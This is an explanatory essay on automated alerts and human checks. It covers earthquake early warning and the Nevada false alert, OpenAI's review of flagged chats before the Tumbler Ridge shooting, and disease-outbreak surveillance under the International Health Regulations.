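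### Checks before and after the alert

People control ShakeAlert mainly by deciding in advance what will trigger an alert. Officials set the public threshold at magnitude 4.5, below the level where damage is likely, because the first estimate may be too low. They accept many alerts for harmless earthquakes in order to miss fewer dangerous ones, as *Status and performance of the ShakeAlert earthquake early warning system* (Lux, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes.

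Requiring several stations to agree filters out some of the false alarms that a human checker would otherwise catch. A passing lorry may shake one instrument, but it rarely shakes four spread over many kilometres in the order that a P-wave would. Lux and colleagues found that 94 of the 95 events that reached the public threshold between October 2019 and September 2023 were real earthquakes. By comparison, 17.8% of Copenhagen's cardiac arrest alerts were real.

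Before releasing new software, engineers test it on recordings of past earthquakes from the West Coast and Japan. McGuire and colleagues describe two of the scores the engineers use. The first is the share of strongly shaken places that would have had at least ten seconds' warning, and the second falls when alerts go to places that hardly shook. A version that alerted everyone to every earthquake would do well on the first score and badly on the second.

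The software also waits five seconds before sending alerts further than 100 km from the epicentre, and then uses the latest estimate to decide how far to extend them. In the Prattville earthquake of May 2023, the first estimate was magnitude 6.4, but five seconds later it had dropped to 5.5, so the delay prevented a needless alert to Sacramento.

On 24 August 2026, an institute in Chengdu, China, issued a false alert for a magnitude 7.7 earthquake five seconds after a tremor that the national network measured at 4.7. The institute revised its estimate to 6.4 at the sixth second and 3.7 at the seventh (Reuters, *Chinese research institute apologises after sparking alarm with 7.7 quake alert*, 2026). Waiting two more seconds would have avoided the panic, but people close to a real magnitude 7.7 earthquake may need the warning sooner.

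### The Nevada false alert

At 8:07:09 a.m. on 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert issued a message about a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada. It predicted moderate shaking in Carson City, light shaking in Reno and weak shaking in Sacramento, according to the USGS's *Post-ShakeAlert Message Summary* (2025). People as far away as San Francisco received phone alerts telling them to take cover, and at least one television station, KTVU, reported the earthquake.

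The USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026), published on 13 January, traces the error to five seismometers near the California–Nevada border. Three gave false readings because of a communications fault between Reno and the data centres. The fourth had malfunctioned, and the fifth, in a town, picked up local noise. The software's safeguards against such signals "proved insufficient". In Graff's account, Christie Rowe, director of the Nevada Seismological Laboratory, says a faulty power system at one station contributed. Angie Lux of the Berkeley Seismology Lab says the system should have discarded the bad data.

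Agreement between stations is strong evidence only if their errors are independent. Suppose each station has a one-in-1,000 chance of giving a false reading in a given few seconds. If the errors are independent, the chance that four particular stations all give false readings in the same few seconds is one in a trillion. But if a single fault, also with a one-in-1,000 chance, can corrupt three of them together, only one more false reading is needed, and the chance rises to about one in a million.

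In Nevada, five stations similarly appeared to agree, but the USGS lists only three separate causes, and three independent readings would not have met the four-station minimum. EPIC and FinDer could not make up for this by checking each other because both rely on seismic stations. The satellite positioning stations have largely separate communications, but they did not affect a magnitude estimate of 5.9.

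Testing had not removed the problem either. Many of the simulations that McGuire and colleagues describe leave out delays in data transmission, and faults are common in the field. Cal OES says about 30% of California's stations need some maintenance each month, though often only a software update. Engineers had also seen stray signals before. Lux, Saunders and colleagues (2026) report in *ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System performance* that during the magnitude 7.0 Cape Mendocino earthquake of December 2024, a false trigger from one station happened to keep the estimated location accurate.

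Officials called the Nevada alert the first of its kind since public warnings began in 2019, though an earlier alert may also count. *CEHC Professor Examines Earthquake Post-Alert Messaging Following False Alarm* (Nolan, 2023) describes a May 2020 alert that told residents of Ridgecrest, California, to take cover from shaking that never came, and attributes the alert to a technical error.

### How long the correction took

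Human review after the alert worked, but the public was slow to learn the result. Staff removed the earthquake from the USGS website within moments, according to Graff. The USGS's January account does not include a time for the cancellation. SFist (2025), a San Francisco news site, reported that the agency posted its announcement on X at 8:45, which was 38 minutes after the first message.

FEMA's *Updating and Canceling Alerts* (2020), guidance from the federal emergency agency, says that cancelling a wireless alert stops phone masts from repeating it but sends nothing to the public, so officials need to issue a new message. Sutton and Bertola, in *Seconds Matter*, a podcast on public warnings, argue that the correction should come from the same source and through the same channel as the alert. Otherwise, people may stay frightened and unsure whether they can safely go back to what they were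 doing. Unlike the alert, a correction leaves time for a person to check the facts and the wording.

According to Graff, the immediate fix was to disconnect some Nevada stations temporarily. This reduced the risk of another false alarm but left the system with fewer sensors near any real earthquake there. By mid-January the USGS was working on changes to how the software recognises false triggers, but it did not list any as complete.

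### When automatic action is worth the risk

Automatic warnings are defensible when a human check would take up the warning time and a false alarm does little harm. After a false earthquake warning, people take cover for a few seconds and can stop as soon as they realise nothing is shaking. This argument does not justify an automatic military response, as the false Soviet missile warning of 1983 illustrates.

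People need to act less often than the share of alerts for real earthquakes suggests. In April 2025, a magnitude 5.2 earthquake near Julian, California, triggered about 7.5 million alerts through MyShake and Android phones, according to Cal OES, but caused little or no damage. By the cost rule, taking cover can be worthwhile even if only one alert in a hundred precedes dangerous shaking, but a more disruptive or expensive action is worthwhile only if a larger share of alerts do.

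Operators of machines can reduce the chance of reacting unnecessarily by setting a higher threshold. A railway near San Francisco that slowed its trains only for moderate shaking would not have reacted to the Nevada alert, which predicted no more than weak shaking even in Sacramento. However, McGuire and colleagues find that raising the threshold from light to moderate shaking makes warning times much shorter.

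The kind of action also matters. Emergency braking could throw standing passengers to the floor, and a train stopped between stations may hold up a whole line. Slowing the train automatically does less harm if the alarm is false, and it gives the driver time to ask the control room whether the earthquake is real. SDAO's *Access ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning Messages for Automated Action*, a guide for local agencies in Oregon, says that pilot projects must tolerate false, missed and late alerts, and that their actions must carry no potential for injury, damage or loss. Taken literally, the last condition would rule out emergency braking.

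Some actions may not be worth automating even if the alerts are accurate. Cal OES's *California Earthquake Early Warning Advisory Board Meeting* (2026) compares the benefits and costs of automatic actions at two airports. Shutting off gas would return about $17 for each dollar spent at Los Angeles and $94 at Palm Springs, while stopping lifts would return 20 cents and 4 cents respectively. The comparison does not list the cost of false alarms separately, which might be high for gas if a technician had to restore the supply.

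Repeated false or needless alarms can do harm that is not apparent from any single alert. In June 2026, an overestimated earthquake near Willits, California, led to an alert in Reno, more than 180 miles away. *Unexpected earthquake alert reached Northern Nevadans* (Palma, 2026) quotes Rowe, a seismologist, as preferring an unnecessary alert to a missed one, but other recipients may be less forgiving. McGuire and colleagues expect heavy over-alerting to cause alert fatigue, but say its effects on earthquake warnings are not yet well understood.

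If people learn to wait for the first jolt before taking cover, they are checking the alert themselves and lose the warning. Officials could reduce that risk by sending fewer alerts. McGuire and colleagues calculate that the magnitude threshold for alerts could rise to about 5.5 without making warnings worse in large earthquakes. At that threshold, the Julian earthquake would have set off no alerts if its magnitude had been estimated accurately.

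## Chatbot threat detection and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

A false report that someone is planning a shooting can do more harm than a false earthquake warning, which sends people under a table for a few seconds. It can bring armed officers to the door of a person who was writing a story or was in despair. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, therefore has people review what its software flags before it tells the police about a user. In June 2025 the software flagged an account and staff read the conversations, but the company did not call the police. Eight months later the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, Canada.

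### From a flagged chat to a police referral

According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), software scans conversations with tools including classifiers that sort text into categories, language models that reason about it, and lists that match known harmful material. Trained reviewers examine each flagged conversation, the exchanges around it and the user's earlier behaviour. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on. Staff investigate a small number of cases at greater length, rating the risk against structured criteria, and can consult mental health and behavioural experts. The company notifies the police when it finds an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

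A human reviewer must approve each referral. Reviewers can often tell a novelist, a history student or someone making an angry joke from someone making plans, and they do so more reliably than software. But they read the same text that the software read, much like a doctor who rereads the chart behind a sepsis alert, so they cannot see whether the user owns a gun or has threatened anyone at school. Only someone who knows the user or can visit them could check the flag against other evidence.

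### The account flagged in June 2025

The software flagged the account for possible violent activity. Hindustan Times' *Canada summons OpenAI executives on Tumbler Ridge shooting suspect's ChatGPT use*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the user had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees debated what to do, and some urged OpenAI to contact the police. According to Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*, a police referral required a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. OpenAI decided that the account did not meet that standard, and banned the user without telling anyone outside the company.

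On 10 February 2026 the attacker killed two relatives at home, then five children and an education assistant at the local secondary school, and then died by suicide. The B.C. government (2026) reports that another 27 people were wounded. OpenAI contacted the police after the attack. Once the attacker's name was public, the company discovered that the person had kept using ChatGPT despite the ban.

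Accounts differ on how OpenAI decided not to call the police. Bond's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports allegations by victims and their families that the company's investigators judged the threat credible and recommended calling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but that executives responsible for public relations overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denied that public relations played any part and said that the investigators and the legal department report to him. Reuters' *Families of Canadian mass shooting victims sue OpenAI, CEO Altman* (2026) gives another alleged motive, that reporting the threat would have revealed how many violent conversations take place on ChatGPT.

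No court has tested any of this. Outsiders cannot judge the decision for themselves because OpenAI has not published the conversations and refused the province's request for them (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*).

On the public evidence, the software worked and several people examined its output. The standard for a referral, especially the word "imminent", determined the outcome. The attack came eight months later, so the reviewers may well have been right that nothing was about to happen. Imminence is a sensible condition for forcing entry, but a poor one for deciding whether to look more closely, because it excludes people whose plans are months away, whom the police have the most time to stop.

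### The cost of a lower standard

Suppose that 100 million people use a chatbot and 100 of them are planning a serious attack. Suppose also that detection software flags 90 of those 100, along with one in every 1,000 of the other users. Its specificity of 99.9% is higher than the Copenhagen software's, but it still flags about 100,000 harmless people, so only about one flag in 1,100 is correct.

Reviewers then choose which flagged users to report. A narrow standard requires signs of a specific and imminent plan. A broader one requires only a credible risk, even without a stated target or date, and the loosest covers anyone who might be dangerous. The figures are invented.

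| | Narrow | Broader | Loosest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planners reported | 30 | 60 | 80 |
| Harmless users reported | 100 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Share of reports that are real | 23% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| Planners missed, of 100 | 70 | 40 | 20 |

Under the broader standard, reviewers catch 30 more planners than under the narrow one and report 1,900 more harmless people, or about 63 for each extra planner. The next step adds 400 harmless people for each extra planner. These reviewers are good at their job, since even under the broader standard they reject 98% of the false flags.

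Under the cost rule, the first step is worthwhile if failing to report a planner does more than 63 times as much harm as reporting a harmless user. The police will not prevent every attack they hear about, however. If they prevented one in ten, the attack itself would have to be more than 630 times as harmful as a false report. For a school shooting, many people would still accept that if a false report led to a phone call or a quiet visit, but fewer would if it led to an armed raid.

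One in a million may also be too high. HeadTopics' *Southport Inquiry* reports that evidence to a British public inquiry into the 2024 murder of three girls included a list of just over 30 cases worldwide in which AI systems assisted in mass-casualty attacks. The cases involved eleven models, and ChatGPT alone had 800 million weekly users by October 2025. Nobody can calculate a base rate from the list, because it is surely incomplete and more people plan attacks than carry them out. If the true figure were one in ten million, about 330 harmless people would be reported for each planner under the broader standard.

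Reporting everything the software flags would be worse still. A YouTube executive told the same inquiry that the police would be "inundated" if the site referred all the hate speech it removes, according to LBC's *Police would be 'inundated' if YouTube reported all hate speech, inquiry hears*. The inquiry's barrister was sceptical, and the executive was talking about reporting every item, which is not the only option. In the invented example, human review under the broader standard cuts 100,000 reports to about 2,000.

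### What the police already knew

The RCMP had information that would have changed an estimate of the risk the attacker posed. Officers had visited the attacker's home several times over the years because of mental health concerns, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026), and had apprehended the attacker more than once for assessment under the province's Mental Health Act. They had also seized guns from the home a couple of years before the attack, then returned them after a successful court petition.

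OpenAI's reviewers apparently knew none of this, and the police apparently knew nothing of the chats. In the invented example, about one in 1,100 flagged users is planning an attack. Suppose that a police history like this one is 20 times as common among planners as among other users. If the two signs were independent, about one in 57 flagged users with such a history would be a planner. The signs are probably not independent, because the same distress may cause both, so the real gain would be smaller, but still far more than a reviewer could get by rereading the chats.

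This is a reason to treat a referral as a request for verification. The police can check their records first, and most reports might end there. They could hardly have obtained the information by requesting it from OpenAI, because an officer has to suspect that a person's chats matter before asking for them. In its policy on government data requests, OpenAI (2025) promises to release user data only under valid legal process, or if it believes in good faith that someone faces death or serious injury. Governments made only 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*.

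The province argues in its lawsuit that one phone call to the RCMP could have prevented the attack. That is possible, but the police had already dealt with this household repeatedly. In February they said that they had never before seized either of the guns they believed the attacker had used, and that they did not know where the main one came from. A visit in June 2025 might have found that gun, or it might not have been there yet. A referral can achieve little by itself. The British attacker had been referred three times to Prevent, the UK's anti-terrorism programme, before he killed the girls, and the inquiry found that he could and should have been stopped. In Tumbler Ridge the police investigation was still open in September 2026, and the coroner had announced an inquest, according to Narcity's *RCMP boss Duheme says it's still too soon to release details*.

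### People in distress

Many of the people a lower standard would catch are in danger themselves. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning, or 1.2 million people a week according to Briefly's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*. No police force could visit them all, and visits can go badly wrong. An inquiry in New South Wales, Australia, counted 52 people in mental distress who died in interactions with the police between 2019 and 2023, and noted that many people in distress are afraid to seek emergency care. If users expect a chatbot to report them, some will stop confiding in it, and the software will lose information it needs to detect threats.

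OpenAI mostly handles these cases without the police. It trains ChatGPT to give details of local crisis services and encourage people to contact a professional or someone they trust. Briefly reports that, by the company's account, ChatGPT fails to do this about 9% of the time. Since autumn 2025, parents have been able to link their accounts to a teenager's. They cannot read the conversations, but the company may notify them when both its software and its reviewers detect signs of acute distress. It shares only what a parent needs to keep the child safe. In April 2026, it said it would soon let adults name a trusted contact who could receive similar notices.

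A parent or friend who gets such a notice can go and talk to the person, which a reviewer cannot do. In most families, a mistaken notice also does less harm than a mistaken police visit, though perhaps not when the parent is causing the distress.

The notices depend on the system first flagging a conversation. JURIST's *Canada mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (2026) describes a lawsuit over the death of a 24-year-old woman. Her mother says that her daughter repeatedly talked to ChatGPT about suicide and that the system never flagged the conversations. If that is true, no reviewer had a chance to help.

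### OpenAI's revised criteria

Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, summoned OpenAI's executives to Ottawa two weeks after the attack. In a letter to Solomon dated 26 February, O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote that its more flexible reporting criteria now allowed for the possibility that a user might be about to commit violence without having discussed the target, means or timing in a chat. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have reported the account it banned in June 2025. O'Leary also promised a direct contact for the Canadian police, better detection of people the company had already banned, and periodic reviews of the software's alert thresholds.

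The statement about the banned account is weaker evidence than it sounds, because by February everyone knew what the user had gone on to do, and few people would have said that the new criteria still excluded the case. A fairer test would mix the conversations with hundreds of others and give them to reviewers who did not know which user became violent. The share of the other accounts they reported would show how often the new standard leads to reports on people who did not become violent.

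O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun refining its criteria with outside experts "several months ago", but the company did not answer when Global News asked exactly when the changes took effect. If they took effect before 10 February, rechecking accounts banned under the old criteria might have led to a report before the attack. Hospitals that lower an alert threshold can rescore patients still on the ward, and a company could recheck its recent bans in the same way. Solomon similarly told OpenAI in March to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year, according to Osman (2026), in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town in April for not alerting the police.

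OpenAI said in a post on 30 October 2026 that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of the year. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) notes that the post does not break the referrals down by place or outcome, or give a figure for any earlier quarter. OpenAI had 800 million weekly users a year before, so 200 referrals is about one for every 4 million users, which suggests that the standard for referral is still fairly narrow. HeadTopics describes the referrals as concerning credible and imminent attack planning, and reports that Brian Fishman, OpenAI's head of strategic risks policy, told the British inquiry that experts on the legal team make the judgement calls.

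The count does not show whether those decisions are good ones. To show that, OpenAI would have to publish how many flagged users its reviewers considered and how many of the referrals the police found to be justified. For the second number, the police would have to report back, as clinicians at the Johns Hopkins hospitals did when they recorded a verdict on each sepsis alert. Even then, little would be known about the users whom reviewers decided not to report unless one of them was later arrested. OpenAI plans to publish its first safety report early in 2027.

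The October post also announced a step with no human check. When a conversation shows signs that someone is fixating on violence, ChatGPT will be able to end the chat by itself, and after several such chats OpenAI may pause the account. This is easier to defend than an automatic call to the police, because wrongly ending a chat does little harm to most users, though it may do more to someone who is lonely or desperate. Ending the chat also cuts off a conversation from which a reviewer might have learned more. A ban likewise removes the user from view, and it does not alert anyone who could help. Since July 2026, OpenAI has at least notified parents with linked accounts when it closes a teenager's account over violence.

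### Lawsuits and the duty to warn

Seven families sued OpenAI in April 2026, and thirty more people who were at the school sued on 2 September. On 21 September, British Columbia and the local school board filed a suit in San Francisco. They want OpenAI to pay for policing, health care and a new school, and they are asking the court to order changes in how the company handles conversations that could lead to violence, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

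In *B.C. sues OpenAI*, a commentary on the complaint, Sharma (2026) finds that the complaint's first claim rests on a 1976 California Supreme Court ruling about a psychotherapist's duty when a patient threatens violence. No court has applied that duty to an AI company. Field (2026) reports in *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* that OpenAI told the court in November that it should not have to meet the standard for therapists. OpenAI has also asked the court to dismiss dozens of the earlier claims, arguing that the cases belong in British Columbia.

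One weakness in the comparison with therapists is that a therapist knows the patient, can ask what a remark meant and can arrange another appointment, while OpenAI's reviewers see typed text from a stranger. With poorer evidence, the same duty would produce more false reports. However, the province is suing over one account that staff had already read and, it alleges, wanted to report. A court could limit the duty to cases like that, but a company could then reduce its liability by having staff read fewer conversations.

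One family wants a broader order that would require OpenAI to alert the police when its systems identify someone who poses a "real-world risk of violence", according to WFTV, a Florida television station. This is close to the loosest standard in the table, and it would be looser still if "systems" meant the software alone, with no human review.

### The privacy objection

Canadian privacy law says that companies "may" disclose personal information to the authorities when they believe there is a risk of significant harm, but does not require them to, according to Global News' *OpenAI's handling of Tumbler Ridge shooter info opens regulation questions*. In BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, Sharon Polsky, president of the Privacy and Access Council of Canada, asks how far private companies "should be compelled to work on behalf of the state". People tell chatbots things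 they would not tell a friend, and a duty to report would turn those conversations into a source of police leads. Most of the people reported would have done nothing wrong, and in some places a police record of a mental health crisis could follow them for years.

OpenAI already scans conversations and has staff read some of them, which weakens the privacy objection to police reports for flagged users, though facing an officer is more serious than losing an account. A stronger argument for a public reporting standard is that under present law each company decides for itself when to report. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the only people examining the safety systems are those who profit from them. A company that does not report a user avoids the trouble of a mistaken report, and until the lawsuits it faced few consequences for a missed attack.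 A public standard would take the decision away from companies without necessarily lowering the threshold for reporting.

Solomon has asked for something similar, saying in BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure* that Canadians deserve to know how reviewers decide, where the thresholds are and how companies weigh privacy. Damages alone would not provide this information. They punish companies for attacks they failed to report but not for harmless users they report by mistake, so a cautious legal department would report far more people. A law that created a duty to warn could offset this by also requiring companies to publish how many of their reports were unfounded.

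## Disease outbreak signals and the duty to verify them

OpenAI decides for itself when to tell the police about a worrying user, but a treaty governs the equivalent step for possible disease outbreaks. When the World Health Organization (WHO) finds a report of a possible international emergency, it must ask the government concerned whether the report is true, and the government must give a first reply within 24 hours. The government, which has doctors and laboratories near the event, therefore checks what analysts and software have found in the news. The check depends on the government's honesty and its laboratories, and a death in Siberia and an Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo tested both in 2026.

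### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends, which ran from 2008 to 2015, was the best-known attempt to track a disease without waiting for doctors' reports. Google's engineers compared 50 million common search terms with figures from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on doctor visits for flu-like illness and kept the 45 that matched best. The CDC published its figures a week or two late, while Google could estimate flu levels from the previous day's searches.

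Google Flu Trends underestimated the first wave of the 2009 swine flu pandemic. In the winter of 2012–2013, its estimate of the share of doctor visits due to flu-like illness was about double the CDC's figure. The political scientist David Lazer and colleagues, writing in *Science* in 2014, found that its estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks starting in August 2011. Projecting forward from three-week-old CDC figures would have been more accurate.

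One cause was how the engineers chose search terms. They matched 50 million candidates against only 1,152 data points, so some terms were bound to fit by accident. They had already removed searches about high-school basketball, whose season coincides with flu season. People's search habits also changed. News about a bad flu season probably prompted healthy people to look up symptoms, and Google had begun suggesting related searches. As the link between searching and being ill shifted, the estimates became less accurate.

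The error was easy to find because the CDC kept collecting its own flu data. Lazer and colleagues showed that regularly readjusting Google's estimates and combining them with the CDC's older figures worked better than using either source alone. This method needs a steady supply of case data, which is available for seasonal flu but not for an unknown illness in a remote town.

### From news reports to verified events

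Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS), the main system for spotting outbreaks in public information, points analysts to reports they can open and check. It does not estimate case numbers. WHO and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre developed it, and it has gathered news, social media and official web pages since 2017. In some African countries it also covers local radio, according to ICT&health's *How data and AI help detect and fight Ebola outbreaks* (2026). More than 125 countries now use it, allAfrica's *WHO Pandemic Hub Sets Ambitious Goal to Detect New Outbreaks* reports.

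Software does most of the work at the start of the process and people do nearly all of it at the end.

| Stage | Software | People |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Collects articles and tags them by disease, symptom and place | Choose the sources and filters |
| Filtering | Shows the articles that pass the filters | Set the selection criteria |
| Triage | Groups and sorts articles | Read them and pick out "signals", such as unusual clusters of deaths |
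| Verification | Gives little help beyond finding further reports | Check official sources and ask the government |
| Risk assessment | Sometimes supplies forecasts | Judge how far the disease could spread and how much harm it could do |
| Public notice | Distributes the notice | Decide whom to tell, and what |

There is too much information for anyone to find outbreak signals by reading newspapers. According to WHO/Europe's *2025* (2025), WHO's European office analysed more than 110,000 pieces of information between July and December 2025 and identified 35 new public health risks and 56 new events, or about one risk or event for every 1,200 items.

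*Event-based surveillance in Republic of Korea* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that EIOS collected 99,945 items for South Korea's disease control agency from June to October 2023. Eight trained staff picked out 2,844 signals and checked them against press releases, official statements and replies from embassies and foreign health authorities. They kept 425 (about 15%) as events that might threaten the country, and published information on 96. Some of the rejected signals may have been true reports of outbreaks that posed no danger to Korea.

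The Korean team detected eight events an average of 20 days before WHO posted them. WHO posts an event only after verifying and assessing it, so the 20 days include the time that takes and don't measure how much later WHO learned of the events. In seven other cases, the Korean team learned of the event from WHO's own site.

### The cost of reading everything

An analyst could miss fewer outbreaks by following more sources. Martín-Sánchez, Esquevin and colleagues (2026), in *Design and implementation of an evaluation framework*, measured what that would require of Germany's public health institute. For two weeks in July 2023, the officer on duty screened articles from 56 chosen sources as usual, while an evaluator screened more than 1,000 sources. The team reported 20 signals in that time.

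| | 56 sources | Over 1,000 sources |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | 1,138 | 35,546 |
| Signals captured on the day, of 20 | 15 | 16 |
| Articles per signal | 76 | 2,222 |

The longer list captured one more signal and was typically half a day faster, but it also returned 34,408 more articles. Assuming ten seconds per article for illustration, reading them would take one person about 96 hours, which is more than two working weeks. The institute might still accept the extra reading if the additional signal were the start of a pandemic, but nobody knows in advance which signal that will be. A tired analyst reading 3,500 articles a day may also miss signals that one reading 114 would catch. The evaluation didn't measure this, because it counted a signal as captured if any article mentioned it, whether or not an analyst noticed.

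Another reason the 75% and 80% sensitivities are probably too high is that Martín-Sánchez and colleagues divided by the signals their own team had reported, which leaves out any outbreak that everyone missed. They also found that only 35 of the 56 sources were active in December 2023. Sixteen of the others had supplied no articles, although EIOS did not list them as inactive. An analyst who saw no news from one of these sources could not tell whether the country had nothing to report or the feed had stopped working.

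Better software could take over some of the reading. Kim and colleagues suggest using AI to remove irrelevant articles and identify signals more accurately. According to the EIOS newsletter, version 2.0 of EIOS came out in September 2025 with new AI functions and a multilingual interface. Both evaluations used data from 2023, so neither tested these functions. A filter that learns from past outbreaks could also remove important articles without the analyst ever seeing them. For example, an article about deaths from an unknown cause, in a place with few past reports, may look least like the examples the filter learned from.

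Analysts also have to avoid counting copies as confirmation. Fifty newspapers may carry the same agency story, and their agreement then confirms no more than that of the Nevada seismic stations that shared a communications fault. In the German routine described by Martín-Sánchez and colleagues, the officer on duty checks a signal against official sources and makes a first assessment, and the whole team decides at a daily meeting whether to report it. The typical delay between finding a signal and reporting it was two days, or one working day.

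### What the International Health Regulations require

Unlike a national team, WHO can invoke a legal duty to reply when it asks a government to confirm a report. Article 9 of WHO's *International Health Regulations (IHR 2005)* (2005) lets WHO consider reports from sources other than governments. Before acting on one, it must consult the country where the event is allegedly happening and try to obtain verification. Under Article 10, that country has 24 hours to acknowledge the request or give an initial reply, and to supply the public health information it has. WHO must also offer to help assess a possible international emergency. If the country declines and the danger is serious enough, WHO can share what it knows with other governments.

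Governments amended the regulations in 2024. Tractatenblad's *International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), the official Dutch publication of the changes, lists Article 10, but not Article 9, among the amended articles. The 24-hour duty to reply is still in force.

Article 6 separately requires countries to report on their own initiative. In the amended text published by the Council of the EU, a country must notify WHO of a possible international emergency within 24 hours of assessing the information. The period starts at the assessment, not the first death, so a government that is slow to assess an event may not yet have broken the rule. A question from WHO under Article 10 starts a new 24-hour period, which the government cannot postpone by delaying its assessment.

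Most outbreaks spread over days or weeks, so WHO can usually take a day to check a report, a delay that would make an earthquake warning useless. It has good reason to check, because false reports of plague or Ebola can lead other countries to close borders and stop trade.

### Suspected plague in Irkutsk

On 2 October 2026, an employee of a plague research institute in the Siberian city of Irkutsk died of severe pneumonia, three days after entering hospital. The media reported that doctors suspected pneumonic plague, which spreads through the air, and that she had caught it at work. WHO learned of the death from these reports, according to its *Pneumonia of undetermined etiology* (2026).

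WHO asked Russia for information the next day, a Saturday, and Russia replied on Tuesday, according to Arab News' *WHO chief urges transparency amid Russia plague reports* (2026). The Korea Times' *Russia tells WHO there are no plague cases in Siberian city* (2026) reports that Moscow had earlier told WHO it was investigating plague as a possible cause. Russia may therefore have acknowledged the request in time but given its substantive answer later. It said that the city had no recorded case of plague and that tests for dangerous pathogens were negative. It was not clear at first whether these included tests on the woman herself.

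After the reply, WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, still publicly asked what had caused the pneumonia, which pathogen had prompted the precautions at the hospital, and whether a second employee was ill. Meanwhile, WHO rated the risk as moderate to low for the region, low for Russia and very low for Europe. Its later notice says that Russia reported negative tests for the dead woman and her contacts, none of whom fell ill, and denied any accident at the laboratory. The notice lists the lack of a confirmed diagnosis as a key uncertainty. The Ukrainian news agency UNN's *The Russian Federation refused to disclose data to the WHO* (2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, says that WHO asked five times for more information and that officials kept repeating their public statement.

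How much a denial should reassure anyone depends on how often that government would deny a real outbreak. Let *r* be the chance that the report is true before the government answers, and *d* the share of real outbreaks it would deny. If a government with no outbreak always says so, the chance that the report is true after a denial is:

*r* × *d* / (*r* × *d* + 1 − *r*)

Suppose the report has a 20% chance of being true. A denial reduces that to about 1% if the government would deny only 5% of real outbreaks, and to 11% if it would deny half of them. If it would deny every one, the chance stays at 20%. Nobody can reliably estimate this denial rate, *d*, for Russia. But the government had an interest in the answer, since the suspected source was a state laboratory, so its reply was a weaker check than an outside laboratory's result would have been.

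The passage of time provides a check that is harder for a government to control. Pneumonic plague usually makes people ill within a few days, and a government can hide one death more easily than a growing number of severely ill people in several hospitals. WHO found no evidence of continuing transmission, which makes an uncontained outbreak unlikely but doesn't show what killed the woman or whether the laboratory is safe.

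WHO has little power to compel a better answer, because the regulations carry no penalties. In Fakti's *Pneumonia death in Russia exposes weaknesses in health regulations*, the law professor Lawrence Gostin warns that non-compliance makes new diseases more likely to get out of control. Another academic, Rujin Habibi, fears that incomplete information will provoke hasty measures such as border closures. Such closures also give governments a reason to hide outbreaks.

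### Ebola in Ituri

Unlike the Russian government, the Congolese government confirmed its outbreak within hours of the decisive test. But local laboratories had the wrong test, and warnings took months to reach anyone who could act on them.

On 5 May 2026, WHO received an alert about an unknown illness with high mortality around Mongbwalu, a mining town in Ituri province. Four health workers had died within four days, according to WHO's *Ebola Bundibugyo Virus Disease Outbreak* (2026). Response teams went to the area, and on 15 May the national laboratory in Kinshasa identified the Bundibugyo virus, a rarer relative of the virus that causes most Congolese Ebola outbreaks.

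The tests and the transport of samples caused much of that ten-day gap. allAfrica's *Ebola* (2026) explains that the rapid test most common in the field detects only the Zaire strain, so the first samples tested in Ituri's capital, Bunia, came back negative. Two samples taken on 3 and 7 May reached Kinshasa only on 14 May, in small quantities and without proper refrigeration. Staff there worked until four in the morning and used three testing platforms before they got positive results, in eight of 13 samples.

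The formula for denials also applies to laboratory tests. The field test had a sensitivity of zero for Bundibugyo, so *d* was 1 and a negative result should not have made anyone less suspicious of that strain. The negative result did rule out the more common strain, which a doctor could easily have mistaken for ruling out Ebola. The ICIR's *WHO declares Ebola outbreak in DRC, Uganda global emergency* (2026) notes a 2012 outbreak of Bundibugyo in Province Orientale, which then included Ituri.

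During the ten days without a diagnosis, WHO and the Congolese authorities investigated on suspicion but did not announce an Ebola outbreak. This fits the cost rule, since sending a team to take samples does little harm, while an emergency declaration can disrupt travel and trade across a region. The government declared the outbreak on the day the result came back, and Tedros declared an international emergency within three days. According to The Whistler's *DRC-Uganda Ebola Emergency Followed IHR Procedures*, this was the first time a director-general had done so before convening the expert committee that advises on such decisions.

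The earlier signals had not led to action. allAfrica's *Congo's Ebola Epidemic May Have Gone Undetected for Months* cites a Red Cross report of widespread fear in the Mongbwalu area from 30 March, after a series of deaths, and reports that residents were describing suspicious deaths by the end of April. ABC News' *WHO says Congo's Ebola outbreak started months before it was declared* (2026) reports that WHO dates the start to February. Tasamba (2026), in *Study suggests Congo's Ebola outbreak began months before detection*, reports that researchers who interviewed about 100 people, including coffin makers and cemetery guards, put the start in January or earlier. They identified more than 500 suspected cases before 15 May, about twice the official count of 246 on that date.

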